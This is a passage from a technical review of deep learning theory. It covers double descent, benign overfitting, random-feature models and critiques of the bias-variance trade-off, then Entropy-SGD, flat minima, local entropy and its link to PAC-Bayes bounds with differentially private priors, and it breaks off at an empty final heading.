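Classical statistics explains the first fall and the rise in test error through bias and variance. If the same model is trained on many separate training sets, bias is the difference between its average prediction and the correct answer, and variance is how widely its predictions scatter around their average. For squared error, the expected error is the squared bias plus the variance, plus any noise in the test labels. According to the textbook bias-variance trade-off, larger models have less bias and more variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases. The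 trade-off doesn't explain why test error would fall a second time.

### The curve and the small-norm explanation

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues named the curve in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2019) and proposed that it is common to many kinds of model. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) lists similar earlier observations by Opper in 1995 and 2001 and by several other groups in 2017 and 2018.

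In their clearest experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 10,000 MNIST digits, keeping the first layer at its random starting values and fitting only the output weights. When many sets of weights fitted the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm. With 10,000 random features, just enough for an exact fit, the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the test error fell below that of the best smaller model. The kernel method that corresponds to infinitely many features had an even lower error.

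Belkin and colleagues argue that a larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, so the lowest norm among those fits can be smaller. In the experiment, the norm peaked at the threshold and then fell along with the test error. They also used random ReLU features to fit curves through ten points. The norm, scaled for the number of features, was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features looked much smoother. The explanation works only if smooth, small-norm functions suit the task, as Belkin and colleagues found for MNIST and several other datasets.

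They saw a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The threshold was near 40,000 weights (about 50 hidden units), which is the number of examples multiplied by the ten outputs. The same rule would put the threshold for ImageNet near a billion weights. The rule is only a rough guide, since Inception V3 fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with a small fraction of that many weights.

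Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians overlooked the curve because classical linear models used a small, fixed set of features, and users of more flexible models almost always added regularisation, which flattens the peak.

### Model size, training time and sample size

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the curve in modern networks. They varied the width of residual networks and five-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also varied the width of transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained on translation. They trained for a long time, up to 4,000 passes through the data for the residual networks. In some runs, they gave a fraction of the training images random wrong labels.

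On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the residual networks' test error only levelled off near the threshold. Adding wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, a peak appeared without added noise. Wrong labels, data augmentation and extra examples all make the training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise strengthens the peak, and that some combinations of model and task have no peak.

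To describe all these changes together, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure $T$ as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T) = \max\{\, n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. They hypothesise that raising this complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, but may raise the error when the two are close. The definition covers the whole training procedure, so the hypothesis predicts double descent in training time and sample size as well as in model size.

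- **Training time.** With noisy labels, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network came close to fitting the training set, and fell again. A medium-sized network that could only just fit the data had a U-shaped curve, and a small one improved throughout.
- **Sample size.** Extra examples can move a network from well above the threshold to just at it. Some transformers did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. For some convolutional networks, four times as many images brought no improvement.

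The hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands, because Nakkiran and colleagues cannot predict how wide the critical region around the threshold is, and inside that region the test error may rise or fall.

Double descent over training time may also have a separate cause. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) argues that different parts of a model learn at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve. If one curve comes later than another, their sum can fall twice. This can happen in models too small to fit their training data, where no interpolation threshold is involved. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites a similar analysis of linear models, in which label noise and unequal learning speeds produce the effect.

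### The peak in linear regression

A small example shows why an exact fit is most fragile at the threshold. Suppose a model has two weights and two training inputs, (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), whose labels are wrong by −0.1 and +0.1. To fit these errors, the weights must shift by (−0.1, 2). The inputs are nearly the same, so the second weight must change a lot to fit opposite errors. With a third feature, equal to 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, the smallest shift that fits the errors is about (−0.1, 0.02, 0.2), roughly a tenth as long.

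McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, proves a general result about how adding features changes the singular values of the matrix $X$ whose rows are the training inputs. These values measure how strongly $X$ stretches different directions, and a fit divides the noise in each direction by the corresponding singular value. The smallest singular value cannot rise as features are added up to the threshold, and cannot fall as more are added after it. Sensitivity to noise is therefore usually greatest at the threshold.

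*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) calculates the size of the peak. In its simplest case, each label is $x\cdot\beta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $x$ is a vector of $p$ features and the true weights $\beta$ have squared length $r^2$. The features are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated and each with variance 1. The model fits $n$ examples by least squares and takes the minimum-norm solution if there is more than one. Let $\gamma = p/n$. The excess error, which leaves out the noise in the test labels, is the average squared distance between the fitted weights and the true ones.

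1. Below the threshold, least squares would recover $\beta$ exactly if there were no noise. The noise shifts the weights by an average squared length of $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. For Gaussian features this trace averages $p/(n-p-1)$, which approaches $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ as $n$ and $p$ grow.
2. Above the threshold, the fitted weights are a combination of the $n$ training inputs, so they miss any part of $\beta$ outside the space that those inputs span. An $n$-dimensional space in random position captures a share $n/p$ of the squared length of $\beta$ on average. The fit therefore loses $r^2(1-1/\gamma)$.
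3. The noise term above the threshold contains $XX^\top$ instead of $X^\top X$, which swaps the roles of $n$ and $p$. It approaches $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$.

Together these give

$$\text{excess error} = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2mm] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1\gamma\right)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1. \end{cases}$$

With $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$, the values are as follows.

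| Parameters per example, γ | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

The error peaks and then falls again, but the largest model is not the best. Above the threshold, the error reaches its lowest value, about 3.5, near $\gamma = 1.8$. It then climbs back towards 5, the excess error of always predicting zero, as the fit loses more of the signal. The model with half as many parameters as examples does much better than any exact fit.

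The same numbers show that more data can increase the error. A model with 1,000 weights has an excess error of 3.5 with 500 examples, 10.5 with about 909 and 1.0 with 2,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* studies this effect.

### When larger models do better

In the isotropic case, the true function always depends on exactly the features that the model has, so a larger model has to learn a function of more features. Usually, though, a small model lacks some of the features that the true function depends on. The missing features act as extra noise, and adding them to the model turns some of that noise into signal.

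Suppose the features left out of the model carry a share $(1+\gamma)^{-1.5}$ of the signal, with $r^2$ and $\sigma^2$ as before. The lowest excess error is then about 4.9 below the threshold and about 4.3 above it, where the minimum is near $\gamma=3.5$. The best model is now overparameterised, but it improves only modestly on predicting zero, and the error rises again for very large models. Hastie and colleagues find the same pattern when the features missing from small models carry enough of the signal.

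The error keeps falling only if the features are correlated. Hastie and colleagues study the case where every feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables, and the label depends only on those variables. Adding a feature is like adding a thermometer to a room, where averaging more readings gives a better estimate of the temperature. Most of the features' variance then lies in a few directions, which also determine the label. For natural choices of the settings, the test error falls throughout the overparameterised range and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. Large networks often seem to behave the same way.

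They also pass the inputs through a random layer of neurons and, for one class of activation functions, find the same limiting error as for Gaussian features. This makes it more likely that the linear results carry over to networks in the lazy regime. The results do not cover networks that learn their features.

### Benign overfitting

Uneven variance also explains how a model can fit noisy labels exactly at little cost. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives conditions under which the excess error of the minimum-norm fit goes to zero as the data grow, even though the model fits all the noise. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along uncorrelated directions. Set aside the $k$ largest, where $k$ is the smallest number for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times $n\lambda_{k+1}$. Up to constant factors, noise then adds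 an error of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right),\qquad R=\frac{\left(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

$R$ is the effective number of small directions, and equals their actual number when they all have the same variance. Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero:

- $k/n$, so that there are few large directions compared with the number of examples;
- $n/R$, so that there are many more small directions than examples, and the noise spreads thinly across them;
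- $\sum_i\lambda_i/(n\lambda_1)$, so that the small directions do not together drown out the signal.

For the earlier kernel example, with 10 large modes, 1,000 small ones and 50 examples, the formula gives $10/50+50/1{,}000=0.25$, close to the 0.29 from the learnability formula. Fitting the noise should therefore add about a quarter of its variance to the test error. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 small directions of variance 0.0001, the extra error falls to about 2% of the noise variance. Isotropic features fail the third condition when there are more features than examples. At $\gamma=10$, fitting the noise adds little to the test error, but the fit loses nine-tenths of the signal.

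*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) describes the many small directions as self-induced regularisation. They affect the fit to the large directions much as a ridge penalty would, while still letting the model match every training label.

One example from the 2019 paper, in which the variances decay exponentially to a small constant floor, shows how delicate the balance is. Overfitting is benign there only if the number of directions grows faster than the number of examples, and the total variance in the floor grows more slowly than the number of examples without becoming exponentially small relative to it. The result also assumes that the average label is a linear function of the features. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that without this assumption the minimum-norm fit generally does not approach the best linear predictor,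 even when the variances are ideal. For nonlinear networks, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, report recent proofs that relate the change from harmful to benign overfitting to sample size and signal strength, but say that a complete theory of double descent in such networks is still missing.

### Width as a substitute for averaging

Random-feature models, like the one in the MNIST experiment of Belkin and colleagues, are closer to neural networks than plain linear regression is. Mei and Montanari derived their exact test error in the limit where the numbers of features, examples and input dimensions grow together. d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, split this error into four parts, according to which random ingredient causes it:

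- noise variance, from the errors in the training labels;
- initialisation variance, from the random first layer;
- sampling variance, from the choice of training inputs;
- bias, which remains after averaging over all of these.

With almost no regularisation, the variances due to noise and initialisation grow without limit as the number of features approaches the number of examples, and shrink once features outnumber examples. The sampling variance and the bias stop changing when the two numbers are equal, so noise and initialisation account for the whole peak in test error and the whole second fall.

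To check this, d'Ascoli and colleagues studied ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained on the same data with different random first layers. For an infinitely large ensemble, the test error stays constant as width grows beyond the threshold, because averaging has already removed the fluctuations that extra width would reduce. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly found that ensembling real networks helped a great deal near the threshold.

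This fills a gap in the NTK account, which explained why widening a network need not raise its error but not why the error would keep falling. The error falls because a network of finite width departs randomly from its infinite-width limit, and these departures shrink as it widens. The first layer is not trained, so the improvement does not come from better features. The calculation also leaves out the randomness of SGD and relies on the non-rigorous replica method, although its predictions closely match simulations with only 200 input dimensions.

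### Removing the peak with regularisation

A model at the threshold does badly because it has to fit every label exactly, and a ridge penalty removes this requirement. Hastie and colleagues show that in the isotropic case the best penalty always gives a lower error than the minimum-norm fit. At the five values of $\gamma$ in the table, it brings the excess error down to about 0.7, 1.6, 2.0, 3.1 and 4.6. The peak disappears, and the error rises steadily with $\gamma$. The best penalty is unknown in practice, but Hastie and colleagues prove that cross-validation, which tests each penalty on held-out examples, finds one that is equally good in the limit.

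However, an exact fit is sometimes as good as a penalised one. In the model with a few hidden variables, the best penalty shrinks to zero when there are very many features.

Ordinary training includes several kinds of regularisation, so the peak may rarely matter in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. But not every regulariser removes it. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained convolutional networks with data augmentation, the peak still appeared, but at a larger network size.

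### Does the curve overturn the bias-variance trade-off?

The equation that splits squared error into bias and variance is an identity, so no experiment can refute it. The disagreement is about the textbook rule that bias falls and variance rises as a model becomes more complex. If complexity means the number of parameters, the rule fails in the linear example, where the error due to noise falls from 10 to 0.1 as $\gamma$ rises from 1.1 to 10.

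Curth and co-authors argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of model complexity. Their case is clearest for the random forests of Belkin and colleagues, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Belkin and colleagues made the trees larger up to the threshold, then added more trees to the average, which reduces variance. Test error begins its second fall at this switch.

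For linear regression, Curth and co-authors count effective parameters instead. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the count is $n$ times the average squared length of these weights on new inputs. In the isotropic example with $\sigma^2=1$, this equals $n$ times the error from noise. The models with $\gamma=10$, $2$ and $1.1$ have about $0.1n$, $n$ and $10n$ effective parameters, and their errors are 4.6, 3.5 and 10.5. Plotted against the effective count, the error is U-shaped again. This makes the second fall look less paradoxical, but the count is the noise variance rescaled, so it restates the fall in variance more than it explains it.

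Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, adds that classical statistics often measured in-sample error rather than error on new inputs. In-sample error uses the training inputs again with freshly drawn noise in the labels. A model that fits exactly repeats the old noisy label at each training input, so its in-sample error is always $2\sigma^2$, half from the old noise and half from the new, and cannot fall again. In her regression experiment with 100 examples, the second fall appeared only on new inputs.

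She also shows that the textbook rule can fail without overparameterisation. A nearest-neighbour method predicts the average label of the $k$ closest training examples, and is most complex when $k=1$. In her simulation, raising $k$ from 1 towards 10 lowered both the variance and the bias on new inputs. The bias can fall because the single closest example may be far from the new input, and the average position of several neighbours can be nearer.

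Much of the original claim still holds despite these arguments. Engineers choose the actual number of parameters, not the effective number, and they care about new inputs. The curve is useful to them because it shows that a model only just large enough to fit its data may be the worst choice. Nakkiran and colleagues widened each network while keeping the rest of the training procedure the same, so their experiments also have no change of axis like the one in the forests. The 2023 analysis covers trees, boosting and linear regression, but not deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) accepts that the curve is real, but argues that it is not unique to deep learning and that PAC-Bayes bounds can track it.

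### Bayesian treatments and other loss functions

Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, ask whether the double descent curve conflicts with Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Bayesian methods compare models by their evidence, the probability that a model gives to the data after averaging over its prior on the weights. A large model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so the evidence tends to favour smaller models. Polson and Sokolov argue that how well a large model predicts depends on its prior, so one with a suitable prior can also predict well even when the evidence favours a small model.

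In linear regression with a Gaussian prior of variance $r^2/p$ on each weight and the correct noise variance, the posterior mean prediction is the same as that of ridge regression with the best penalty, which has no peak in test error. If the noise variance is instead assumed to be almost zero, the peak returns, because noisy labels are treated as almost exact and the prediction approaches the minimum-norm fit.

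Polson and Sokolov also fit polynomials to 20 noisy points from a sine curve. The test error is lowest at degree 5, peaks near degree 20 and falls again beyond degree 30. They conclude that using a very large degree lets one skip the search for the best degree and "get a good model for free". Their comparison does not support this advice, because it shows only that degree 50 does better than degree 20, not that it does as well as degree 5.

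Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, found that the second fall can be of little use. Survival models estimate the time until an event such as death or relapse, often using data from patients who have not yet had the event. Liu and colleagues tested four neural survival models on synthetic data. In the two that treat time as continuous, the test loss fell a second time but stayed above its earlier minimum. In the two that divide time into intervals, the loss dipped briefly after the threshold and then rose sharply.

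Liu and colleagues attribute the difference from ordinary regression to the loss function. Squared loss can reach zero with finite weights, so a larger model can find an exact fit with smaller weights. Many likelihood-based losses approach their minimum only as the weights grow without limit, so no exact fit has the smallest weights. This cannot be the whole explanation for classifiers, because cross-entropy also approaches its minimum in this way, and Nakkiran and colleagues saw a clear second fall in image networks trained with it. However, they measured the share of wrong answers, while Liu and colleagues measured the loss, which can rise when a model becomes overconfident even if its answers stay the same.

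## Entropy-SGD: training towards wide regions of low loss

Ordinary SGD lowers the loss at a single setting of the weights. Entropy-SGD (Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues, 2016) also takes account of the loss at nearby settings. It is based on the hypothesis that solutions in wide regions of low loss generalise better than those in narrow ones. This hypothesis is older than the algorithm and has roots in information theory and statistical physics.

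### Flat minima as short descriptions

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where all weight settings have similarly small error and give almost the same outputs. They introduced the idea in an earlier conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*.

Their argument is based on the number of bits needed to specify the weights. Suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1. If it can vary within an interval of width 1/8 without affecting the outputs much, 4 bits are enough to specify it. If the interval is only 1/512 wide, 10 bits are needed. A network in a flat minimum therefore has a shorter description, and the principle of minimum description length favours such models. PAC-Bayes compression bounds later used short descriptions to derive guarantees on generalisation.

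Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's algorithm, flat minimum search, fits a box around the current weights within which the outputs hardly change. It then minimises the training error plus a penalty that falls as the box grows. In one test, the class of a point in the plane depended only on its first coordinate, and because of noise, no method could get an error below 9.27%. Ten networks trained in the usual way on 200 examples ended about 1.2 percentage points above this limit on average, and ten trained by flat minimum search less than 0.1 points above it. Flat minimum search also switched off 19 of the 20 hidden units and the irrelevant coordinate. This left a much smaller working network, so the test does not separate the effect of flatness from the effect of network size.

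### Dense clusters of solutions

The second origin of Entropy-SGD is a puzzle about very simple networks. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015), in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, studied a perceptron whose $N$ weights can each be only +1 or −1. It outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. With random labels, an exact fit almost always exists for up to about $0.83N$ examples, and several simple algorithms found exact fits for $0.69N$ to $0.75N$. This was puzzling because earlier calculations had shown that typical exact fits are isolated. Moving from one to another requires flipping a number of weights proportional to $N$, so a search that changes a few weights at a time should get stuck.

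Baldassi and colleagues resolved the puzzle by giving more weight to solutions that have many other solutions nearby. This revealed extremely dense clusters that the usual calculation misses because they are rare. If there were $e^{100}$ isolated solutions and $e^{50}$ clustered ones, a random draw would almost never find a cluster. To measure density, they introduced local entropy, the logarithm of the number of solutions at a given distance, divided by $N$. Numerical experiments indicated that the simple algorithms end up in the dense clusters. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) extended the result to weights with more than two possible values.

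The evidence on generalisation is mixed. When a second perceptron, the teacher, supplied the labels, solutions in dense regions predicted new labels better than typical solutions did. But the teacher, which makes no errors, was as isolated as a typical solution, so a solution can generalise well without lying in a dense region. Dense clusters also exist for random labels, where no solution can generalise, so density can at most help to choose among exact fits when the labels contain a pattern. The calculation relies on the non-rigorous replica method, although Baldassi and colleagues found supporting evidence in simulations.

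### The curvature of trained networks

Chaudhari and colleagues looked for similar regions in networks with continuous weights. At the end of training, they computed the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure curvature, so moving a distance $d$ from a minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\lambda d^2/2$.

For a small convolutional network with 47,658 weights, trained on MNIST to a test error of 2.4%, about 94% of the Hessian's eigenvalues were smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude. The largest was almost 40 and the most negative was −0.46. A step of 0.1 along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue would therefore raise the loss by about 0.2, while the same step along most eigenvectors would change it by less than a millionth. A small fully connected network and a recurrent network for text had similar spectra.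 For a CIFAR-10 network with 1.6 million weights, the exact Hessian took too much computation, so the team approximated it from the size of the gradients, and again about 95% of the values were close to zero.

These measurements show that ordinary training already ends in regions that are flat in most directions. Chaudhari and colleagues did not compare these networks with ones that fit their training data but generalise badly, so the measurements don't show that flatness improves generalisation.

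### Local entropy as a training objective

For continuous weights, an integral replaces the count of nearby solutions. If $f(w)$ is the training loss, the local entropy at $w$ is

$$F(w,\gamma) = \log\int \exp\left(-f(w') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w'\|^2\right)dw'.$$

The first term in the exponent favours settings $w'$ with low loss, and the second favours settings close to $w$. The constant $\gamma$, which Chaudhari and colleagues call the scope, controls the size of the neighbourhood. A large $\gamma$ confines the integral to weights very near $w$.

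A model with one weight shows the trade-off between depth and width. At the bottom of a valley with lowest loss $\ell$ and curvature $h$, the local entropy is

$$F = -\ell + \frac12\log\frac{2\pi}{h+\gamma}.$$

Suppose one valley has a lowest loss of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, and another, far away, has a lowest loss of 0 and a curvature of 100. With $\gamma=1$, their local entropies are 0.47 and −1.39, so the Entropy-SGD objective favours the wide valley even though its loss is higher. With $\gamma=10{,}000$, they are −3.79 and −3.69, so the objective favours the deeper valley. In a network with many weights, the advantage of width adds up over all the directions in which one valley is wider.

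Averaging the loss $f$ itself over a neighbourhood can create a false minimum between two narrow valleys, at a point where the actual loss is high. Local entropy averages $e^{-f}$ instead, so settings with a high loss contribute little.

The integral is impossible to compute for a large network, but its gradient has a simple form. Differentiating the exponential with respect to $w$ multiplies it by $\gamma(w'-w)$, and differentiating the logarithm divides by the whole integral. The result is an average:

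$$\nabla_w F = \gamma\big(\langle w'\rangle - w\big),$$

where $\langle w'\rangle$ is the mean of $w'$ under the probability distribution proportional to the exponential in the definition. To increase local entropy, the weights should move towards the average of the nearby low-loss settings. If two equally deep valleys lie near $w$, the wider one contributes more to this average.

### The algorithm

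Entropy-SGD estimates the average with a short inner loop of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added random noise. With the right amount of noise and enough steps, SGLD draws samples from a chosen distribution. Each update of the weights $w$ has four steps.

1. Copy the current weights to an explorer $w'$ and to a running average $\mu$.
2. Move the explorer with a small batch of data: $w' \leftarrow w' - \eta'\big[\nabla f(w') + \gamma(w'-w)\big] + \sqrt{\eta'}\,\varepsilon z$. The first term in brackets lowers the loss, the second pulls the explorer back towards $w$, and $z$ is Gaussian noise.
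3. Update the average, $\mu \leftarrow 0.25\mu + 0.75w'$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 5 and 20 times.
4. Move the weights towards the average, $w \leftarrow w - \eta(w-\mu)$.

Step 4 leaves out the factor of $\gamma$ in the gradient formula because $\gamma$ changes during training and would change the step size too. Chaudhari and colleagues start with a small $\gamma$, so that the explorer can travel far, and then usually increase it to make the search more local. On MNIST, $\gamma$ started at 0.0001 and grew by 0.1% at every update, which makes it ten times larger after about 2,300 updates.

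The running average gives the explorer's latest position a weight of 75%, and the latest two together about 94%. With an outer learning rate $\eta$ of 1, which Chaudhari and colleagues used at the start of most of their runs, one full update therefore moves the network's weights almost to where the explorer stopped.

### Results on images and text

Chaudhari and colleagues compared Entropy-SGD with SGD or Adam on five tasks. The passes in the table include the inner loop, so they are a fair measure of the computation used. The last two rows give perplexity, a measure of error in text prediction. A perplexity of 78 corresponds to a choice among 78 equally likely words.

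| Task and network | Entropy-SGD | Passes | SGD or Adam | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.37% | 120 | 1.39% | 66 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.50% | 80 | 0.51% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 7.81% | 160 | 7.71% | 180 |
| Penn Tree Bank, words | 77.66 | 25 | 78.6 | 55 |
| *War and Peace*, characters | 1.217 | 25 | 1.226 | 40 |

On images, Entropy-SGD and SGD had the same test error to within the variation between runs. On text, Entropy-SGD did about 1% better with roughly half the passes through the data. Some other settings also differed. For example, the Entropy-SGD runs used less dropout on MNIST and, unlike the SGD runs, used momentum on the Penn Tree Bank.

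The results therefore support Entropy-SGD as a fast optimiser more than they support the hypothesis about width. Entropy-SGD always reached a lower training loss than the baseline. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as a sign that wide valleys are also deeper, but better optimisation alone could explain it. They measured curvature only for networks trained with SGD or Adam, so they did not check whether Entropy-SGD ends in flatter regions. Added noise alone does not explain its performance, since plain SGLD did worse, with errors of 0.63% on MNIST and 9.89% on CIFAR-10 after many more passes.

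### The stability theorem and its assumption

Chaudhari and colleagues also argue theoretically that Entropy-SGD generalises better than SGD. Their argument uses uniform stability, the largest change in loss that replacing one training example can cause. Hardt and colleagues had shown that SGD is more stable when the loss is smoother, and that the expected generalisation gap is no larger than the stability bound. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore still have to show that local entropy is smoother than the original loss.

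Near a given point with Hessian $H$, the gradient of the new objective is approximately

$$-\nabla F \approx \left(I+\frac{H}{\gamma}\right)^{-1}\nabla f.$$

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, this divides the slope by $1+\lambda/\gamma$. If $\lambda=9\gamma$, the slope falls to a tenth. If $\lambda$ is near zero, the slope stays the same, and if $\lambda$ is near $-\gamma$, it becomes enormous. To exclude these cases, Chaudhari and colleagues assume that no eigenvalue lies between $-2\gamma-c$ and $c$, for some small positive $c$. The stability bounds of the two algorithms after $T$ steps then satisfy

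$$\epsilon_{\text{Entropy-SGD}} \lesssim \left(\frac{G}{T}\right)^{\beta\left(1-\frac{1}{1+c/\gamma}\right)}\epsilon_{\text{SGD}},$$

where $G$ limits the slope of the loss and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope changes. The bound for Entropy-SGD is smaller whenever $T$ exceeds $G$.

Chaudhari and colleagues call the assumption "admittedly unrealistic", and their measurements contradict it. About 94% of the eigenvalues in the MNIST network are close to zero, a range where the theorem assumes there are none. They still expect the conclusion to hold roughly, but do not prove it. In any case, the random-label experiment rules out uniform stability as an explanation.

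In *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, Dziugaite and Roy (2018) pointed out a further problem, caused by the algorithm's noise. SGLD with noise level $\varepsilon$ samples from a distribution in which a factor $\tau = 2/\varepsilon^2$ multiplies both terms of the exponent. Local entropy is defined with $\tau=1$, which requires $\varepsilon\approx1.4$, but Chaudhari and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ between 0.0001 and 0.001, so $\tau$ is between 2 million and 200 million. According to Dziugaite and Roy, this makes the limit on the objective's slope about a million to a hundred million times larger, and the argument for extra smoothness fails.

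Less noise also weakens the preference for width. In the two-valley example with $\gamma=1$, width gave the wide valley an advantage of 1.96, enough to outweigh a loss difference of 0.1. With $\tau$ at 200 million, and the objective divided by $\tau$ to keep the loss on the same scale, the advantage is only about $10^{-8}$. Even a million such directions would add only 0.01. Entropy-SGD may still favour wide regions in practice, because the random choice of batches adds noise and the inner loop is too short to sample accurately, but the formula for local entropy would not explain why.

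### Local entropy as a PAC-Bayes objective

Local entropy has an exact connection to PAC-Bayes bounds. Let $L(w)$ be the average training loss on $m$ examples, let $L(Q)$ be its average over weights drawn from $Q$, and let $P$ be any prior. Then

$$-\log\int e^{-mL(w')}\,dP(w') = \min_Q\Big[m\,L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big].$$

To see why, define $Q^*$ as the distribution proportional to $e^{-mL}P$. Writing out the KL divergence gives, for every $Q$,

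$$m\,L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)-\log\int e^{-mL}\,dP.$$

The last term does not depend on $Q$, and the divergence from $Q^*$ is never negative. The minimum is therefore at $Q=Q^*$, where that divergence is zero.

Now let $P$ be a Gaussian centred on $w$ with variance $1/\gamma$ in every direction. Its density is proportional to $e^{-\gamma\|w-w'\|^2/2}$, which is the distance term in the definition of local entropy. With $f=mL$, the integral on the left is then the local entropy integral up to a constant factor, and so

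$$F(w,\gamma) = \text{constant}-\min_Q\Big[m\,L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_w)\Big].$$

Maximising local entropy over $w$ is thus the same as minimising the bracket over both $Q$ and the centre of the prior. The bracket is also the part of a PAC-Bayes bound that training can change. For a loss between 0 and 1, one version of the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true loss}(Q) \le 2\left[L(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right].$$

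Dziugaite and Roy prove the equivalence for any bounded loss, with suitable scaling constants.

The PAC-Bayes theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the sample, but Entropy-SGD chooses the prior's centre by training on that sample, so the usual guarantee does not apply. Chaudhari and colleagues had already noticed a "moving prior" when they compared their method with variational inference, a way of approximating Bayesian posteriors.

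The moving centre removes the main penalty on memorisation. In Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bounds, the fixed prior made the KL term much larger for random labels than for true ones. If the prior moves with the weights, their distance from the start no longer adds to that term. Only the width of the final region matters, and a region that fits random labels can be wide enough.

Dziugaite and Roy confirmed the problem in experiments on a two-class version of MNIST. With random labels, Entropy-SGD overfitted at noise levels of 0.005 and below, and the original setting for this dataset is far below that. At a noise level of 0.01, the generalisation gap was small on both true and random labels, but test error on true labels was higher than SGD's.

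### A private prior and its cost

Dziugaite and Roy restore a guarantee by using differential privacy to limit how much the prior can depend on any single example. A randomised procedure is $\epsilon$-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\epsilon$. A prior chosen by such a procedure can reflect the general distribution of the data but very little about the particular sample. The PAC-Bayes theorem still holds for this prior if the right-hand side of the bound includes an extra term, usually about $2\epsilon^2$.

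To make the centre of the prior private, they draw it at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta F(w)}$, instead of maximising $F$. Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the draw favours high local entropy. If the loss has a range of $L_{\max}$, one draw has a privacy level of

$$\epsilon = \frac{2\beta\tau L_{\max}}{m}.$$

For MNIST, with 60,000 examples, they chose $\beta=1$, $L_{\max}=4$ and $\tau=\sqrt m\approx245$. This gives $\epsilon\approx0.033$ and an extra term of only about 0.002. Setting $\tau$ to 200 million would make the guarantee worthless, because $\epsilon$ would be over 26,000.

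Dziugaite and Roy's modified algorithm, Entropy-SGLD, adds noise to the outer update as well as the inner one, so that the weights approach a random draw from the required distribution. On two-class MNIST with true labels, its test error was about 2% and the bound was about 3%, compared with bounds of 16% to 22% in 2017. On random labels, it did not overfit even after thousands of passes. However, Dziugaite and Roy call these bounds optimistic because they assume that the algorithm has fully converged to the required distribution, which nobody can check.

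However, Entropy-SGLD had five to ten times the test error of SGD and learned much more slowly than Entropy-SGD. On CIFAR-10, one of the better settings had a training error of about 6%, a test error of 19% and a bound of 32%. Its privacy level of 0.32 makes the extra term about 0.2, which by itself raises the bound from 6% to roughly 32%, so nearly all of the bound's looseness comes from the privacy requirement. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that differential privacy may be stricter than necessary, and that a weaker form of stability might allow both a useful bound and a lower error.

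### Later entropic algorithms
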